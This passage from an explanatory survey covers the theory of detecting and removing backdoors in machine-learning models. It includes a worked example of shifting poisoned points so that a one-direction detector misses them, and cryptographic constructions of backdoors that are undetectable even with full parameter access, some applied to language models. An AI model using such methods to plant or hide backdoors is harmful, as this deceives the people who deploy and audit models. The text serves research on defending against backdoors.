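The secret list is an abstract attack, so Pichler and colleagues also built one that changes what a classifier does. Their data are points on a plane, with the class labelled +1 scattered around (1, 1) and the class labelled −1 around (−1, −1). The detector multiplies each point by its label, projects the result onto a fixed direction $v$ = (0.981, 0.196), and tests whether the projected values follow the distribution expected of clean data. A typical clean point has a projection of 0.981 + 0.196 = 1.18.

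An attacker who knows $v$ can shift points in a way that does not show in the projection. The paper's formula moves a point at (1, 1) to about (−1.70, 2.50) and changes its label to −1. Multiplying by the label gives (1.70, −2.50), and projecting that onto $v$ gives 1.18 again. The attacker did this to about half of 150 points. The trained classifier's decision boundary moved, but the test gave a p-value of 0.24, far too high to raise an alarm.

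This detector is easy to evade because it examines only one direction. Checking a second would expose this attack, but the attacker could then look for a shift that passes both tests. The example shows why Pichler and colleagues insist that the attacker move last.

### What a detector has to assume

Pichler and colleagues call universal detection "an exercise in futility" and conclude that a working detector must be adversary-aware. This awareness can be explicit, as in the TrojAI classifiers, which are trained on models with known backdoors, or implicit, as in Neural Cleanse, which searches for an unusually small patch and so assumes that triggers are small. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection works in specific settings, and the success of both methods is consistent with the theorem.

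They also show that assumptions can be enough. If the defender can narrow the set of possible attacks enough that an algorithm can learn from clean data to recognise anything abnormal, then with enough clean samples a detector can do almost as well as one that knows the backdoor distribution. The theorem is therefore no reason to abandon detectors designed for a stated set of attacks.

The theorem's worst case is also unrealistic, because the clean data are spread evenly over every possible sample. Nearly all the "images" are therefore random noise, and there is nothing to learn from them. The argument could probably be adapted to real photographs, which also vary enormously. A more serious objection is that the secret-list attack need not do any harm. Clean data could have contained every poisoned sample, and the proof does not show that training on these samples would create a trigger.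 The theorem thus limits the detection of tampering with data, which is a broader task than detecting models that misbehave. The limit might not apply to a detector that could ignore harmless tampering.

The bound doesn't limit the detection of attacks with a conspicuous trigger either, because $\beta$ is 0 when poisoned samples never occur in clean data. A detector that knew the clean distribution exactly would spot the sticker on the stop sign at once, but buyers don't have that knowledge and often don't see the training data at all.

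The definition covers only attackers who poison the data and leave the training algorithm alone, whereas many of the backdoors described earlier came from people who controlled the whole training process. The impossibility result still holds for these stronger attackers, because they can choose only to poison the data. However, the guarantee for small problems doesn't protect against an attacker who edits the parameters directly.

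Pichler and colleagues also complain that almost all studies of defences test only models with backdoors and leave out the false positive rate on clean ones. A detector that flags every model would look perfect in such a test. TrojAI avoided this problem because about half its models were clean. Wang and colleagues also tested clean counterparts of their backdoored models, but only a handful.

### Backdoors with a secret key

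The hypothesis-testing result applies to detectors with unlimited computing power. By assuming that a detector has to finish in a reasonable time, cryptographers can prove that a particular backdoor escapes all such detectors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

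A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if every efficient detector $D$ flags backdoored and honest models almost equally often:

$$\left| P(D \text{ flags a backdoored model}) - P(D \text{ flags an honest model}) \right| \approx 0$$

The two probabilities are the true and false positive rates, so such a detector has a ROC-AUC of about 0.5. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size. Two versions of the definition differ in what the detector may see:

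| What the detector may see | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to its queries | Any classifier | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Parameters, architecture and training data | Networks trained with random Fourier features | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard |
| Parameters, architecture and training data | One-hidden-layer networks with random weights and a common activation function, ReLU | Finding a fully connected group hidden in a random network of links is hard |

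The result for query access uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, so output-based inspection cannot detect the backdoor with any feasible number of queries. This construction does not hide its extra machinery, so someone who reads the parameters might notice it. They would then have grounds to reject the model but still could not find a working trigger.

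Backdoors are much harder to hide from an inspector with full access to the model, and the proofs for this case cover far fewer models. One proof covers random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer consists of fixed random weights and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training method, and changes only the random numbers, replacing them with others that look random but contain a hidden key. Anyone who could detect these backdoors efficiently could also solve the lattice problem, and so break encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Nobody has proved that the lattice problem is hard, but many experts have tried and failed to solve it.

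Static inspection cannot succeed against such a backdoor unless one of these assumptions is false. The result also limits tests of robustness. Suppose that an ideal training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in these classifiers, the backdoored versions would look exactly like the robust ones, but every input to them would have an adversarial example. No efficient test of the finished classifier could then certify that it is robust.

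These networks have a single hidden layer, unlike those that companies deploy, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe the full-access construction as a proof of concept. They leave open whether it would survive further training. They show that any network can be rewritten, without changing its answers, so that further training by gradient descent has no effect on it, and the signature-based backdoor can survive this way. The lattice-based backdoor has another weakness because the attacker activates it by adding the same secret pattern to every input. Anyone who sees an altered application next to the original can work out the pattern and use it.

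### Extensions to deeper networks

Later constructions apply to more realistic models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) shows how to plant backdoors that are undetectable even to someone with full access to the model, in a wider class of networks than before and in language models.

The method in that paper relies on obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that scrambles a program so that nobody can learn how it works from its code. In this setting, even models without a backdoor have to contain obfuscated programs, and obfuscation is far too slow for practical use.

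In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) backdoored ordinary pre-trained image classifiers, including a vision transformer. They proved that the backdoored models are computationally indistinguishable from clean ones, under an assumption related to the one for random ReLU networks. In tests on nine combinations of model and dataset, Neural Cleanse and two other trigger-inversion methods had an average advantage of 0.12 over guessing. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time.

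Their guarantee depends on what counts as a clean model. A trained network has one fixed set of weights, so they compare the backdoored network with copies of the clean one that have random noise added to their weights. They argue that a sound detector must accept these copies because the copies give the same answers as the original. That is reasonable, but a defender who has the original weights could ask why a supplier added noise to them. The backdoor also reduced accuracy by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points. Unless the noisy copies lose as much, measuring accuracy would help to distinguish them from the backdoored network.

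Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed the limit on the detector's computing power. Their backdoored and honest models are close in total variation distance, so even a detector with unlimited time has only a small advantage. The result covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input values into $m$.
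- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, as pixel values are.

The distance between the models is at most $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Compressing 10,000 values into 100 makes this term 0.1, so "undetectable" is a weaker claim here than in the cryptographic definition. Unlike the backdoor in the loan example, this one lets the attacker change an input substantially while the output stays almost the same, which could help a forbidden item pass as a permitted one.

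Every honestly trained model of this kind also contains such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The attack consists mostly of the dishonest trainer's knowledge of where some of them are, so there is almost nothing to find by inspecting the parameters.

Bogdanov and colleagues also criticise the lattice-based construction of 2022 because its inventors did not check whether outsiders could do as well without the key. An efficient method finds stronger adversarial examples without a key than the backdoor provides, so the backdoor is still undetectable but gives its owner no special power. In the 2026 construction, the owner's advantage grows exponentially with the compression ratio $n/m$.

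### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

The cryptographic results concern a defender who has to judge the model before seeing a trigger. Dynamic inspection has an extra piece of evidence, the input itself. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this case as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$ from a known class.
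2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class, which gives a different answer on $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The positive results require the trigger to be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the honest and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell them apart. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so the results apply only to attack methods that would work for a typical trigger.

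With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for a constant factor and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with 1,000 pixels, $d$ is 1,001. A backdoor that affects one input in a million would then leave the defender an error of around 0.1%, give or take the constant. One that affects one input in a thousand could defeat the defence completely.

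A rarer backdoor is easier to catch. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect model and uses them to predict the answer on the input being checked. The defender makes several such predictions and raises an alarm if most of them disagree with the model's actual answer. A rare backdoor hardly ever corrupts the labels of the random inputs, so the predictions are reliable.

This defence can take far too long to compute. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. For decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But for general circuits of reasonable size, no efficient defence exists if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so a defender needs to know more about the network to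 rely on this approach.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removing any backdoor from a model without first checking for one to washing your hands without first checking for germs. They credit the comparison to Or Zamir.

The proofs start from an old technique for correcting programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 10, keeping only the last digit, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 3 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 4, and asks the program for 3 + 4, then 5 − 4, and then the sum of the two answers, 7 + 1. This gives 8 without the user asking for 3 + 5 directly. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many random numbers is almost always correct, and an attacker who has corrupted the program's answer to 3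 + 5 has little effect on the result.

The same idea works for a model that should be close to a linear function. To find the right output for an input $x^*$, the defender picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, chosen so that each looks like an ordinary input. Suppose the model outputs 7 at position 3 on the line and 11 at position 5. Extrapolating linearly from these outputs gives 1 at position 0, where $x^*$ is, even if a backdoor makes the model output 100 there. The defender repeats this with other points and takes the median of the results.

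The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input values, and the defender needs no labelled data. But small errors at the two points become larger at $x^*$. With 1,000 input values, the basic method needs the model's error on nearly all ordinary inputs to be at most 1/20,000 of the error the defender will accept in the final answer. A second version loses less accuracy if the noise in the true labels isn't malicious.

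Goldwasser and colleagues make no assumption about how the attacker built the backdoor. The defender must know that the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a few other simple types, and must check that the model is accurate on average, which takes only a few labelled samples. Not having to know how the backdoor was built is an advantage where these conditions hold, but the correct label of a photograph is not a simple function of its pixels, and no comparable method exists for image classifiers or language models. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

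The 2022 paper proposed a cruder form of washing, which adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. This removes any backdoor whose trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, or corrupt the model's answers for all inputs close to a chosen one. Adding more noise to counter this makes the model less accurate.

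A client can also try to prevent the backdoor by asking the company to prove that it ran the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data. For the constructions that tamper only with random numbers, the client would also have to supply those numbers or get proof that they were truly random. Proofs of training currently take much more computation than the training itself. They also suit only a client who already knows which algorithm and data to use, and many clients hire an outside company because they lack that knowledge.
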